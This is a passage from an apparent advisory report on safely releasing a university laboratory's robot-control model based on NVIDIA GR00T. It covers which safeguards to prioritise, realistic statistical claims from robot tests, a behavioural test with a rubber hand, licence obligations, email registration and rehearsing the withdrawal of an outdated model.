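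| After | Repair the server for older models for a stated period | Users who can't upgrade | Borrowed |
| After | Practise a withdrawal and count how many users respond | Copies that can't be recalled | Untested |

The laboratory doesn't have time to do all of this equally well, so it should start with the server password, the private address and the stopping test. These take only days and deal with failures that researchers have already demonstrated. The comparison of beginners matters much less for a model that clears cups than for one that can learn any task from a video.

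Claims based on tests on the robot should be realistic. Sixty runs without a fall would establish, with 95% confidence, only that the robot falls in fewer than about one run in 20. That is enough evidence for the instructions to recommend a harness or an empty area around the robot, but far too little to recommend using it in a café full of customers.

Some existing safety tests won't work for the laboratory's VLA because it can't answer in words. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, for example, is a public benchmark that uses images and videos of situations becoming dangerous to test whether a model can identify the risk and when to intervene. The researchers would instead have to watch what the VLA does. They could instruct it to put a cup on an empty tray, then to put the same cup on a tray where a rubber hand is lying. If it carries out both instructions, the card should warn that the model does not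 avoid hands.

Before release, the laboratory should also establish which NVIDIA licence came with its copy of GR00T and name that licence on both GitHub and the model card. If it is the Open Model Agreement, the laboratory can set different terms for its own version, such as a narrow ban on attaching weapons. Those terms wouldn't affect the original GR00T, which anyone could download and fine-tune instead. Under the agreement, the laboratory must also protect NVIDIA against other people's claims arising from the laboratory's use or distribution of the model, so the university's lawyers should read it before release.

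Requiring an email address is a compromise. Some users will give a false address, and others will copy the file from a colleague. A strict identity check would put off students and hobbyists but do little to stop an attacker, who could download the NVIDIA apple model anyway. An address used only for safety warnings is a modest request, and the form should state that purpose.

The laboratory could practice a withdrawal to measure how many users it can reach, a measurement that publishers of robot models currently lack. A month after release, it could publish a slightly improved version and email registered users, asking them to confirm when they have replaced the old file. If only 30 of 100 reply within two weeks, the laboratory will know that a warning about a serious fault might miss most of them. It could then make the example software show a message when someone loads an outdated model,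 before it publishes weights that can do more than clear cups.
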